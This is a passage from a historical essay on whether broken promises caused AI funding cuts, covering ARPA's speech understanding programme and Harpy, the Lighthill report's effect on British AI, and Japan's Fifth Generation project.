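ARPA's speech programme is a much better test of whether broken promises led to cuts, because researchers and sponsor agreed on numerical targets at the start. It also began with researchers promising less than the sponsor wanted. According to Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), Bill Woods, who worked for one of the contractors, recalled that ARPA had asked a group of experts whether they could build, within three years, a system that understood 10,000 words from any number of speakers, in real time and with background noise. They said they could not, but that they had a good chance with 1,000 words and five years if they could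 also restrict what people said.

Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund five more, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Pierce. According to Roberts, Pierce thought a computer could never understand human speech.

The researchers thought a computer would need to use information about language as well as sound. In early experiments, people tried to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of how the frequencies in a recording change over time. Using the spectrograms alone, they misidentified about 25 per cent of the sounds. When they could search a vocabulary by computer and use their own sense of which words go together, they identified 96 per cent of the words. In most of the remaining mistakes, they confused "a" and "the".

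Several laboratories built systems. The most successful, Harpy, came from Carnegie Mellon University, as Carnegie had become. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, describes how his group got there by building a series of systems and discarding them. Hearsay-I (1972) had separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning that exchanged guesses, and it got 69 per cent of sentences wrong over a range of tasks. Dragon (1974) combined all its knowledge in one network and checked every path through it. It got 51 per cent wrong and was five to ten times slower. Harpy, which the group first demonstrated in September 1976, kept the single network but checked only part of it:

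1. Before anyone spoke, the researchers compiled the grammar, the pronunciation of each word and the way sounds change between words into one network. Each path through the network was one way of saying one permitted sentence.
2. When someone spoke, Harpy divided the sound into short segments and compared them with stored examples of speech sounds.
3. After each segment it kept the path that fitted best so far, along with any others that were nearly as good, and dropped the rest. It never went back to a path it had dropped.
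4. At the end, the best remaining path was its answer.

This method is called beam search, and Harpy used it to limit the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search. The restricted grammar helped even more. If any of 1,011 words could follow any other, there would be about 10^15 possible five-word sentences (1,011⁵). Harpy's grammar allowed an average of about 33 words at each point, which leaves about 39 million (33⁵). But Harpy could drop the right sentence too early, and it could not understand anything outside its grammar.

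| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speakers | Many | Five |
| Surroundings | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Adjustment to each speaker | Slight | 20 to 30 training sentences |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Grammar and task | Artificial grammar, narrow task | Artificial grammar, document retrieval |
| Requests misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% |
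| Computing needed per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | 28 million instructions |

Harpy met the targets for vocabulary, accuracy and computing, and beat the last two easily. One could dispute whether five speakers count as "many", or 20 to 30 sentences as "slight" adjustment. In a separate test on spoken digits, using sound examples not tuned to the individual, Harpy's error rate over 20 speakers was 7 per cent. Reddy, who led the group that built Harpy and so wasn't a neutral judge, called the programme one of the few cases in AI of a five-year prediction that came true "on time and within budget".

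The other systems did less well. Reddy says that Hearsay-II, his group's other final system, was about as accurate as Harpy, but by his own figures it misunderstood 16 per cent of requests with a simple grammar and 26 per cent with a harder one, even on sentences from its training data. According to the National Research Council, the researchers never tested the system that SRI built with another contractor.

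### Why DARPA stopped anyway

DARPA let the programme end in 1976 and did not fund the second five years. According to a widely repeated account, the agency had expected a system that could take spoken commands from a pilot, felt duped when the researchers delivered one that understood words only in a particular order, and cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year in 1974.

The records from the time contradict most of this. The programme was still running in November 1975, and Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Harpy ten months later. The 1971 targets specified a quiet room, which rules out a cockpit, and allowed an artificial grammar. Woods described that restriction at the 1975 workshop in front of ARPA's programme manager. Officials may still have been disappointed. Roberts had left the agency in 1973, and his successors may have cared more about a usable device than about the targets he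 had accepted.

The programme manager, Major Carlstrom, opened the workshop by saying that speech recognition was at a milestone but that funding was "reaching a very strained point". He expected the programme to end in another year and thought it would probably be hard for ARPA to keep paying at the same level. The original five-year plan had the programme ending in 1976, so the real loss was the follow-on programme. Carlstrom doubted there would be later funding before anyone had seen Harpy's results, so a failure in the final tests can't explain the funding strain he described, though it may have removed any remaining chance of an extension.

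The programme had started without full details of how to measure success, and some researchers and DARPA managers believed it had missed its objectives. Licklider thought it had met the main ones, but that this "wasn't enough to save it" because it had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Harpy's speed may illustrate what he meant. The target was set for a computer that could run 100 million instructions a second. The group's PDP-10 was more than 200 times slower, so Harpy needed over a minute to process each second of speech. Harpy met its computing target, but an official who came to see it would have found it too slow for conversation.

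Researchers largely kept their promise but still lost funding, probably because money was short and DARPA's managers now wanted something they could use. IBM continued to work on speech, and DARPA resumed large-scale funding in 1984. James Baker, who had built the Dragon system, co-founded a company that in 1997 sold dictation software with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. This was more than twice the vocabulary Roberts had asked for, but it came 23 years after the deadline he first had in mind.

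### Haigh's case against a first AI winter

Haigh's main evidence that the 1970s were not an AI winter is the growth of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society for American computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, near the end of the supposed winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so SIGART was not just growing along with computing. Haigh also finds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

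These figures are strong evidence against a general loss of interest, but they are of little use for judging funding, because joining a society costs little and someone can subscribe to its bulletin without ever having a grant. Haigh accepts that laboratories which depended on DARPA may have suffered. He suggests that their troubles dominate the histories because people from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. At the main AI conference in 1977, attended by nearly 1,000 people, Simon, Minsky, McCarthy and former students from Simon's circle gave most of the nine invited papers.

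Not everyone at the elite laboratories remembered a collapse. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a new student in 1974, recalled a field in "explosive growth". By the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, because methods that worked in simple demonstrations failed on larger tasks.

Nils Nilsson, who worked on Shakey at SRI and saw the robotics cuts firsthand, calls the decade from 1975 "boomtimes" in his history. He says that the Mansfield Amendment and Lighthill's report caused difficulties for basic AI research in the 1970s, but that overall funding from government and industry held up. He credits this to another promise, that AI would soon have important practical applications.

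## The Lighthill report and British AI research, 1972–1983

The Science Research Council was the main funder of university science in Britain, so one bad review could do more harm there than in the United States. In 1971 its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill to review AI. Lighthill was a Cambridge applied mathematician, famous for his work on fluids, who had never worked in AI. He spent about two months reading and consulting researchers, and finished in July 1972. Early in 1973 the council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

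### Three kinds of research

Lighthill divided AI research into three categories by purpose. Category A was advanced automation, the development of machines to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading typed characters or assembling products. Category C was the computer-based study of the central nervous system, which used models that psychologists and biologists could compare with their data. He placed category B between them, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". He used "robot" for any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, so he counted chess programs as robots.

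Lighthill thought automation belonged with control engineering and brain modelling with biology, and that the two had little need of each other. In his view, only robot research could make AI a single field, and the only main justification he accepted for it was its contribution to automation and brain modelling, which he judged to be small. By this standard, robot researchers could not defend their work by pointing to their own discoveries.

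Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, traces this standard to Lighthill's career-long principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. If Agar is right, general-purpose robot research would have done badly in Lighthill's review even if nobody had made predictions about it. Agar also found that Donald Michie, the head of robot research at Edinburgh and Lighthill's main opponent, had drawn almost the same map of the field in 1964. He drew it as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a question mark on the bar.

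### "Past disappointments"

One section of Lighthill's survey compares early hopes for AI with the results. Lighthill wrote that most people in AI admitted to disappointment, and that "in no part of the field" had discoveries produced the major impact once promised.

Lighthill compared AI work on automation with ordinary engineering. A British firm had used classical control methods to build an aircraft landing system, and had satisfied the regulator that it would fail less than once in ten million times. AI researchers had found even printed characters surprisingly hard to recognise, and handwriting seemed out of reach. Lighthill called the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted", and for machine translation he relied on the American ALPAC committee. After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played at the level of English county club players.

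Lighthill did find successes, including the DENDRAL program, which worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings, and the valuable programming languages that AI researchers had produced. But he noticed that programs did well only when programmers had built in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject. He thought this was true even of Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which discussed a table of imaginary blocks in typed English and had encouraged the field more than any other. He praised it warmly but pointed out that it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks.

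The predictions Lighthill quoted were recent. "Able and respected scientists", whom he did not name, had written to him that the 1980s might bring "an all-purpose intelligence on a human-scale knowledge base", and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Both forecasts turned out to be wrong, but their dates were still years away when the council read them. Since people were still making such claims in 1972, Lighthill thought it fair to compare older claims with what had happened, but he gave no authors or dates for the older predictions that he said had failed. The section is therefore good evidence of AI's reputation for exaggeration, but poor evidence that anyone had broken a particular promise to the council.

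### The argument from combinatorial explosion

Lighthill wrote that one general cause of the disappointments was researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. For example, a program might plan how to stack blocks by trying every sequence of moves, with 10 moves available at each step. If it checks a million sequences a second, it needs one second to check every six-move sequence, but more than 11 days to check every twelve-move sequence.

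| Steps in the plan | Sequences to check | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100,000 | a tenth of a second |
| 10 | 10 billion | just under 3 hours |
| 15 | 10^15 | about 32 years |

If a program has 10 possible moves to consider at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. Doubling the number of moves to 20 makes a ten-step search 1,024 times as long.

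Researchers used heuristics to reduce the number of sequences a program had to search. If a rule of thumb leaves only three sensible moves at each step, a 15-step plan involves about 14 million sequences (3^15), which take 14 seconds to search at a million per second. Lighthill agreed that this worked, but he objected that the intelligence in the rule came from the programmer, so a program with excellent rules for stacking blocks was no closer to general intelligence.

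Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex University who wrote the longest reply, said that people in AI had understood the combinatorial explosion for years. He argued that Lighthill was condemning the research needed to find out how to write good heuristics and how a program might develop its own. Nobody could yet know whether heuristics would cope with large amounts of knowledge, and Sutherland called Lighthill's doubt "almost an act of faith". John McCarthy of Stanford, in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, agreed that the field had recognised the problem from the beginning, though he admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

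The arithmetic rules out blind search, which hardly anyone was defending by 1972, but not a better way of getting knowledge into a machine. Lighthill reported a general view that broad systems able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the 20th century, and he refused to speculate beyond that. That forecast held. The general systems of the 2020s acquire most of their knowledge by training on data, so programmers don't have to write rules for each subject.

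### The replies

Sutherland also proposed that B should stand for "basic" research, which would look for the general principles of intelligent behaviour, whether or not animals used them or factories could apply them. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which are test equipment. He argued that aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, links aircraft design to the study of bird flight. McCarthy likewise thought that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main activity, the study of information and problem-solving in their own right. This objection seems right because, as Sutherland pointed out, Lighthill never explained why such a study could not be a science.

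Sutherland thought the wilder forecasts were irrelevant to the merit of the work. He wrote that it would be remarkable if a handful of scientists had matched in 25 years what evolution had taken a million years to produce. McCarthy was more critical of his colleagues. He said that two schemes for general problem-solving had led to published predictions with dates, that their inventors had been mistaken, and that it would be "a great relief" if such people were more guarded. McCarthy himself had bet £250 that chess programs would do much better by 1978, and he lost when the Scottish master David Levy beat the leading program that year.

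The other two replies gave the council little reason to protect AI as a field. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill. He thought "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mix of activities, and said it would be disastrous either to stop supporting them all or to give them privileged access to money. He corrected Lighthill on one point, citing a theorem about heuristic search as proof that general principles existed. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked alongside Michie at Edinburgh, valued AI mainly for what it could reveal about human thought. He introduced the name "cognitive science" for such work, and criticized Lighthill only for paying more attention to the brain's hardware than to its software.

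Even in his defence of AI, Sutherland wrote that Britain had little first-class basic AI research and that much British work was seven years behind the main American laboratories. He thought there were too few good researchers to make it profitable to spend a large sum, such as £1,000,000, at once. He recommended sending young people to America and supporting any good individual for five to seven years. Michie disputed this low opinion of British work. He also complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their views, although Lighthill had listed their names among his sources.

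In 1973 the BBC televised a debate on the dispute, filmed at the Royal Institution in London. Maize's *How to fail and be successful* compares it to a courtroom drama, with Lighthill at a lectern on a raised platform and Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory seated below him. The debate made the dispute famous, but it took place after the council had received the survey and the replies.

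### What the council wanted

Flowers had doubts about AI before Lighthill began. In his letter of invitation to Lighthill, he described AI as the preserve of experts "and perhaps sometimes plausible charlatans". Agar found the letter among Lighthill's papers at University College London and quoted from it on a conference panel transcribed in Handby's *The Coming AI Tsunami*. Agar called the description "an incredible steer", but added that Lighthill did not let others tell him what to do.

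Haigh goes further in *Communications of the ACM*, saying that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. The remark about charlatans doesn't prove this, since it doesn't single out Edinburgh, but the laboratory's history makes it more plausible. Michie had persuaded Longuet-Higgins and Gregory to join him there in the 1960s, with the help of a large grant from the council. They quarrelled over the purpose of the research, because he wanted to build intelligent robots and they wanted to understand minds. According to Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, they also quarrelled over administrative work and access to computers. Gregory left in 1970. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, says that the council heard about the discord and invited Lighthill in response.

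A later letter, which Agar quotes, also supports Haigh. In November 1982 Lighthill wrote to the head of the research council that the changes following his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh, where the main work went well "while Michie moved to the sidelines". The letter shows that Lighthill was pleased with this result ten years later, but it is weaker evidence of what Flowers intended in 1971. The version of the survey that the council received might settle the matter, because it included specific comments on British research that Lighthill removed before publication.

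The cost of equipment was another motive. Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted a PDP-10, an expensive American computer, and Bushell thinks the cost worried the council. Most American AI laboratories used the PDP-10, so a British group without one could not run the American programs. Michie called it embarrassing to have to import a computer and proposed a project to write AI software for British machines. The project would reach full speed by about 1977, but he argued that it would need a PDP-10 to start with. Sutherland agreed that no British group would get far without one. Continued support for basic AI therefore meant that the council would have to fund a large new purchase on top of the existing grants.

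### How much Britain cut

The published survey contained no costed recommendations. Lighthill only predicted that robot research would lose its prestige and eventually its funding if it kept failing. Bushell says that money for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly" after the report. But neither Bushell nor Howe gives the council's spending on AI before and after 1973, so the size of the cut remains unknown.

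Staff numbers are only a rough measure of how much British AI research declined after the Lighthill report. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) describes the years after the report as lean and says that Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979. That number exaggerates the loss to the field, because some of the missing staff were still doing research elsewhere in Edinburgh or at Sussex. In 1974 a university committee recommended keeping AI research but merging most of the groups into one department. Michie got a separate unit and Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex. Two more leading researchers, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, left for Edinburgh's computer science department in 1979.

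A good deal of work survived, including some of the kind Lighthill had attacked. Williams and colleagues date Edinburgh's second robot, Freddy II, to 1973–1976. It had a camera and a mechanical hand, and could assemble a wooden toy from a heap of parts. Research also continued on automated reasoning and on how children learn with computers. By 1977 David Warren and his colleagues had written a compiler for the programming language Prolog on the American machine Michie had wanted. According to Alonso, the British AI society became an independent learned society in 1974.

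Howe writes that the report caused "a massive loss of confidence" in AI that lasted a decade. The later accounts that seem to confirm this are not independent of his. The introduction to an online copy of the *Lighthill Report* uses almost the same words, and Williams and colleagues say they relied heavily on Howe. Howe was running one of the Edinburgh groups when the report appeared, so he knew the events well but had an interest in how people explained them.

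The report probably reduced support for British AI, but a broken promise can explain only part of the loss. Bushell says the council was worried that AI was not delivering promised results, but no dated promise to the council has been found, and the researchers denied that they had failed. The quarrels at Edinburgh and the price of the computer would have given the council reasons to limit funding even without broken promises. Exaggerated forecasts seem to have mattered mainly because they made the field easier to attack.

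### The Alvey programme

Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a government scheme for information technology research and Britain's answer to Japan's Fifth Generation project. *Proposals for R&D in Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems (IKBS)* (Sparck Jones, 1984) reports that a subcommittee of the research council first proposed a programme in May 1982, and that the Alvey Committee proposed a larger version that September. The phrase "intelligent knowledge based systems" avoided the name that Lighthill had discredited, so a count of grants labelled "AI" would miss much of the recovery.

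The programme paid for joint projects between companies and universities. Howe says the Edinburgh department used the new money to grow from 4 academic staff to 15, with robotics among its four main areas. He credits the revival to successful applications, especially expert systems. In October 1982 Needham, who had sided with Lighthill ten years earlier, co-wrote a review that recommended a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh.

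Expert systems were the narrow kind of AI that Lighthill had expected to succeed, and they did not fulfil the predictions in the letters of 1972. In 1986 Lighthill told an interviewer that the field had developed "very much as I forecast".

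## Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1981–1992

American and British researchers had made their promises to government agencies, but in Japan the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) made the promise itself. MITI thought Japanese computer makers had caught up with their foreign rivals and should start to lead. It asked the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body, to work out what kind of computer the 1990s would need. From 1979 a committee under Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo held well over a hundred meetings, and in October 1981 it presented its plan at a conference in Tokyo.

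Engineers had named earlier generations of computers after their parts, from vacuum tubes to large integrated circuits. The committee wanted a fifth generation that would also work differently, by storing knowledge and reasoning with it.

### What the committee promised

The plan summary that JIPDEC (1982) published has very broad social aims. The new computers would raise productivity in farming, distribution and public services, save energy and help Japan cope with an ageing population. People without training would talk to them in everyday language. The committee also wrote that the machines' intelligence would improve "to approach that of a human being". Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, quotes a stronger version from the conference proceedings, with "match" instead of "approach". The summary contains no test for either version, so it would have been hard to show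 that Japan had missed this goal.

Other goals were much more exact. Gaines, a computer scientist in Canada, describes a programme of some 27 projects, most with figures and schedules. A translation system would handle 100,000 words with 90 per cent accuracy and leave the rest to human translators, at no more than 30 per cent of the cost of human translation. This promise was more careful than Dostert's in 1954 because it allowed for human help. A "phonetic typewriter" would take dictation with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, though Gaines gives no error rate for it. Speech mattered more to Japanese users than to Americans because Japanese writing needs about 3,500 characters, and no keyboard yet handled them well enough for routine work. Another program would play the board game Go at the first amateur grade.

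In 1984 Gaines compared these goals with existing research and judged the targets for translation, question answering and speech not very demanding. He based his view of speech partly on the success of ARPA's programme. His judgement looks badly wrong now, but it shows that a well-informed outsider could find the promises reasonable. He also asked whether people were overselling the fifth generation, as they had oversold AI in the 1960s, and whether a backlash would follow.

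### The campaign abroad

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor best known for expert systems, heard the plan as an invited lecturer at the Tokyo conference. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a book about the Japanese challenge. As Haigh recounts in *Communications of the ACM*, Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the US government invested massively in expert systems. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He also had a financial interest in the subject, having co-founded three companies.

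The alarm spread to Britain. A 1984 newspaper article, *Computers that think in Japanese?*, quotes the computer maker Clive Sinclair's endorsement of the book: "If we lose, we are out of the game."

Moto-oka's committee had described what a machine would do after ten years, while Feigenbaum predicted what would happen to American industry if Washington did nothing. Once Washington acted, nobody could test his prediction, because if Japan failed to take the lead, he could credit the American response.

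A White House committee on supercomputers met in January 1983 and reached no consensus, according to the Intelligence Community Staff's *Supercomputers* (1983), a memo to three intelligence agencies. Its writer saw no strong commitment to respond to Japan. The memo's charts took some of the Japanese specifications from the magazines *Byte* and *Computerworld*, and also covered a separate Japanese project to build very fast scientific computers. Gaines complained that much of the press treated that project and the Fifth Generation as one, which could make research on reasoning look like an attack on the American supercomputer industry.

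Warren says in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that the perceived "threat" from Japan stimulated the British government's Alvey programme and MCC, an American research consortium. Japan's promise therefore brought money to AI researchers in Britain and the United States, although neither country had made a similar promise.

### Programs made of facts and rules

In 1982 MITI and private companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to do the work. Its research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, bet on logic programming. An ordinary program lists the operations a computer should carry out. A logic program lists facts and rules, and when someone asks a question, the computer looks for a proof. ICOT started with Prolog, the best-known language of this kind. Here is a three-line Prolog program:

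```
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yuki).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The program contains the facts that Hana is a parent of Ken and Ken is a parent of Yuki. It also has a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. Suppose a user asks whether Hana is a grandparent of Yuki.

1. The computer matches the question to the rule, with Hana as X and Yuki as Z. It now has to find a person Y who is Hana's child and Yuki's parent.
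2. It searches the facts for a child of Hana and finds Ken, so Y is Ken.
3. It checks whether Ken is a parent of Yuki, finds that fact, and answers yes.

Each of these matches is one logical inference, so the answer took three. Engineers measured the speed of such machines in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. The magazine COMPUTE! (1983) put the limit for the big computers of the day at 100,000 LIPS. Moto-oka's committee wanted 100 million to 1 billion. A chart in the intelligence memo equates one inference with 100 to 1,000 ordinary machine instructions, so the target was equivalent to 10 billion to 1 trillion instructions a second.

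No single processor could come close to that, so ICOT planned to use about a thousand at once. Logic programs seemed well suited to this. If Hana has five children, five processors can each check whether one of them has a child called Yuki. The two conditions in the grandparent rule are harder to divide. One processor can look for Hana's children while another looks for Yuki's parents, but both answers have to be the same person.

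Prolog was also a problem. It had no basic way to describe processes running at the same time, according to an account by project researcher Koichi Furukawa, reproduced in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993). A colleague, Kazunori Ueda, therefore designed a new language, GHC, which became the core of ICOT's main language, KL1. When several rules could apply, a KL1 program tested a condition attached to each, committed to one that passed, and permanently dropped the others.

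This made it much easier to coordinate many processors, but KL1 lost Prolog's ability to go back and try another option. Suppose Hana also has a daughter, Emi, who has no children, and the user asks for any grandchild of Hana. A Prolog program that tries Emi first will fail, go back and try Ken. A KL1 program written the same way may commit to Emi and never go back, so the programmer has to write the search by hand. Warren, who worked on logic programming at the University of Bristol, thought this made KL1 too low-level for most users. The change also meant that one inference in KL1 did somewhat less work than one in Prolog, although the original speed target had been set before the change.

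### Money, stages and shrinking goals

MITI paid for the whole project and negotiated the budget with the Ministry of Finance every year. The figures below come from Furukawa's account, with yearly averages added.

| Stage | Fiscal years | Aim | Billion yen | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | 1982–84 | Basic technologies | 8 | 2.7 |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | Small and medium subsystems | 22 | 5.5 |
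| Final | 1989–91 | Complete prototype | 21 | 7.0 |
| Added year | 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives the project's total as 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and says that around 100 young engineers worked on it.

The first product was a workstation that ran Prolog at about 30,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS). Mitsubishi built it, and ICOT had it working by December 1983 as the first in a line of machines called PSI. ICOT then linked several PSI machines together as an intermediate step toward the final parallel inference machines, or PIMs.

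Meanwhile the goals narrowed. The 1981 plan covered translation, speech, pictures and Go as well as hardware. Furukawa, writing as the project ended, describes the committee's goals as a set of hardware and software technologies and a prototype with a thousand processors running at 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, and does not mention the targets for translation and speech. This looks like the rewriting of old expectations that Brown and Michael warn about, though Furukawa may have been summarising only ICOT's share of the plan.

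The way MITI organised the project probably encouraged the narrowing of its goals. Warren thought the ministry had put basic research into a framework meant for industrial development, with fixed phases, milestones and hardware to deliver. Most of the staff came from companies for three years at a time, and he understood that ICOT could not choose most of them. Under those conditions, a machine with a measurable speed was a safer goal than a program that understood Japanese.

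### What ICOT had to show in 1992

ICOT presented its results at a conference in June 1992. Its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* lists what ICOT considered its main achievements, and Warren's evaluation gives the speed.

| Target in the 1981 plan | Result by 1992 |
| --- | --- |
| 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | Over 100 million, counted in KL1 inferences |
| Prototype with 1,000 processors | About 1,000 processors in total, spread over several machines |
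| Knowledge base of 100 to 1,000 gigabytes, with retrieval in seconds | Parallel database software, tested on biological data; the overview gives no size |
| Question answering with 5,000 words and 10,000 rules | A legal reasoning system and other demonstrations; the overview gives no vocabulary or number of rules |
| Translation with 100,000 words and 90% accuracy | No translation system in the overview; Warren mentions programs that analysed natural language |
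| Dictation with 10,000 words | No speech system in the overview |
| Store of 100,000 pictures, with retrieval in a tenth of a second | No picture system in the overview |
| Go at the first amateur grade | Not reached; Go programs got there only in the late 2000s |

ICOT clearly met the lower end of its speed target. Warren called this "quite remarkable", because Prolog had run at 40,000 LIPS at best when the project began. Most of the roughly 2,500-fold improvement came from using many processors. Furukawa's figures imply that each processor in a PIM ran at roughly 200,000 LIPS, only five times the old record. One *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* from 1992 also warns that these "may not quite be the original LIPS". Furukawa expected better chips to bring a large machine to 1 billion LIPS by about 2000.

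ICOT had least to show for the targets that ordinary people would have noticed. Faster inference would probably not have been enough to meet them. The dictation and translation programs that eventually succeeded relied mainly on statistics from recorded speech and translated text. Few people in AI expected this in 1981. Gaines, like many others, thought that better reasoning and more stored knowledge would solve the problem.

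### Why nobody used the machines

Jacques-Louis Lions, a French mathematician, told the Tokyo conference in 1981 that he generally supported the plan but that the planners did not seem to have consulted users enough. By 1992 ICOT had built an impressive computer, but almost no one outside the project used it.

One reason was that ordinary processors improved quickly. Furukawa reported that the number of circuits on a chip quadrupled every three years. If speed rises at the same rate, a special-purpose machine that starts out ten times as fast as an ordinary one loses its lead in about five years, unless its designers keep replacing it. A large manufacturer could pay for new designs out of sales to millions of customers, but ICOT had no sales. By 1992, Warren wrote, advanced commercial processors ran logic programs as well as the PSI machines or better. He thought it very possible that parallel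 computers already on sale could come close to the PIMs if someone moved ICOT's software onto them.

Researchers abroad could read about ICOT's results but could not easily try them on their own problems, because ICOT had written most of the software for its own hardware. It gave the programs away, but the large ones ran only on its PSI and PIM computers. ICOT had also released a version of its programming language, KL1, for Unix, the operating system on most research computers. Furukawa said this version was fine for learning the language but could not run the large programs. Warren doubted that British companies would help pay for further work as long as it required custom hardware.

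Shapiro (1992), an Israeli computer scientist whose own language had influenced KL1, thought ICOT had also developed its applications the wrong way. Its staff had written them in "an artificial setup" to show what the machines could do. He believed that applications should be developed by the people who needed them, where they needed them. The demonstrations had shown that the approach was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives. Warren pointed out that to show this, ICOT would have had to compare its programs with the best conventional ones that took similar effort to write. ICOT's own overview mostly compares running a program on many processors with running it on one, and reports that programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster. A program can speed up that much and still be slower than a well-written program on an ordinary workstation.

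### What the evaluators thought

The foreign experts ICOT invited to judge the project were mostly enthusiastic. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software. Another report, *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, ranked ICOT's work "on par with the best in the world". Warren judged the project a considerable success, and compared building its parallel computer and operating system to climbing Everest or landing on the Moon, which open people's minds but bring no immediate economic benefit.

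These experts knew the work well, but many of them had built their careers on logic programming. Shapiro openly described the evaluation workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials in the room, with one member after another of the "Logic Programming Mafia" praising the project and asking for an extension. He joined in and proposed that ICOT spend about 500 million yen a year on some 50 grants to research groups that would use its software. As far as he knew, the speakers had not coordinated their talks, so he conceded that their shared opinion might be sensible.

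The speakers' criticisms are more informative than their praise, because criticism did not help their case for more money. Most thought the hardware would matter less in the long run than the software, and some called the investment in hardware a mistake. Shapiro admitted that he and others had hoped commercial applications would be well under way by then. Warren wrote that the original announcement had raised expectations the project "could never have satisfied", and that this would make it hard for the world at large to call it a success.

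The press was harsher, and the headline of The New York Times' *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992) was typical of the foreign verdict. But executives in Japan told the newspaper that such programmes could be valuable without producing anything to sell, and that this one had trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. Hundreds is plausible, because if 100 people worked at ICOT at a time and most stayed for three years, between 300 and 400 passed through in eleven years. A figure in the thousands would have to include people who worked on the project inside the companies.

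### Did the missed promise cost anyone money?

In 1984, Drew McDermott warned American researchers of the danger of an AI winter. In his worst case, the Fifth Generation project failed and the Japanese government immediately abandoned computing. The American downturn had begun by the end of 1987, when the Japanese project was in its intermediate stage and more than four years from its final demonstration. MITI was about to raise yearly spending on it by more than a quarter. The project's failure to produce computers that could talk and translate by 1992 therefore cannot have caused the American cuts of 1987 and 1988.

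American officials might still have cut AI funding because they expected the Japanese project to fail. By the mid-1980s, anyone who visited ICOT could see that it was building machines for logic programs and was not about to take over the world computer market. If fear of Japan had brought money into American AI, officials could have withdrawn some of that money when the fear faded. This is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence from American budget records that officials had changed their minds about Japan before they made the cuts.

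The failure was only partly visible to MITI, which paid for the project. MITI could see that ICOT had reached 100 million LIPS and that no industry had grown up around its machines. In a mild official verdict, Yuji Yamadori of JIPDEC, whose summary Kahaner also reproduces, wrote that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent". MITI had planned to fund the project for ten years and funded it for eleven. The last year's budget was about half the average of the previous three, but this is weak evidence of disappointment because the prototype already existed and the added year was for evaluation.

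MITI then paid for a two-year follow-on project. ICOT described the project's purpose as fusing the technology with existing computers, which meant moving KL1 onto the Unix machines that researchers already owned. According to the *FGCS Digital Archive*, a department at JIPDEC publicised the results until fiscal 1998. MITI made a larger commitment to a new national programme, Real World Computing, which was already starting in June 1992. It gave much more weight to pattern recognition and neural networks (programs that learn from examples) than to logic. The ministry had lost interest in one approach to AI and decided to fund another. For a researcher who had spent ten years on logic programming, this could feel much like an AI winter. It was a funding collapse for AI in Japan only if the new programme was far smaller than the old one or other sponsors withdrew.

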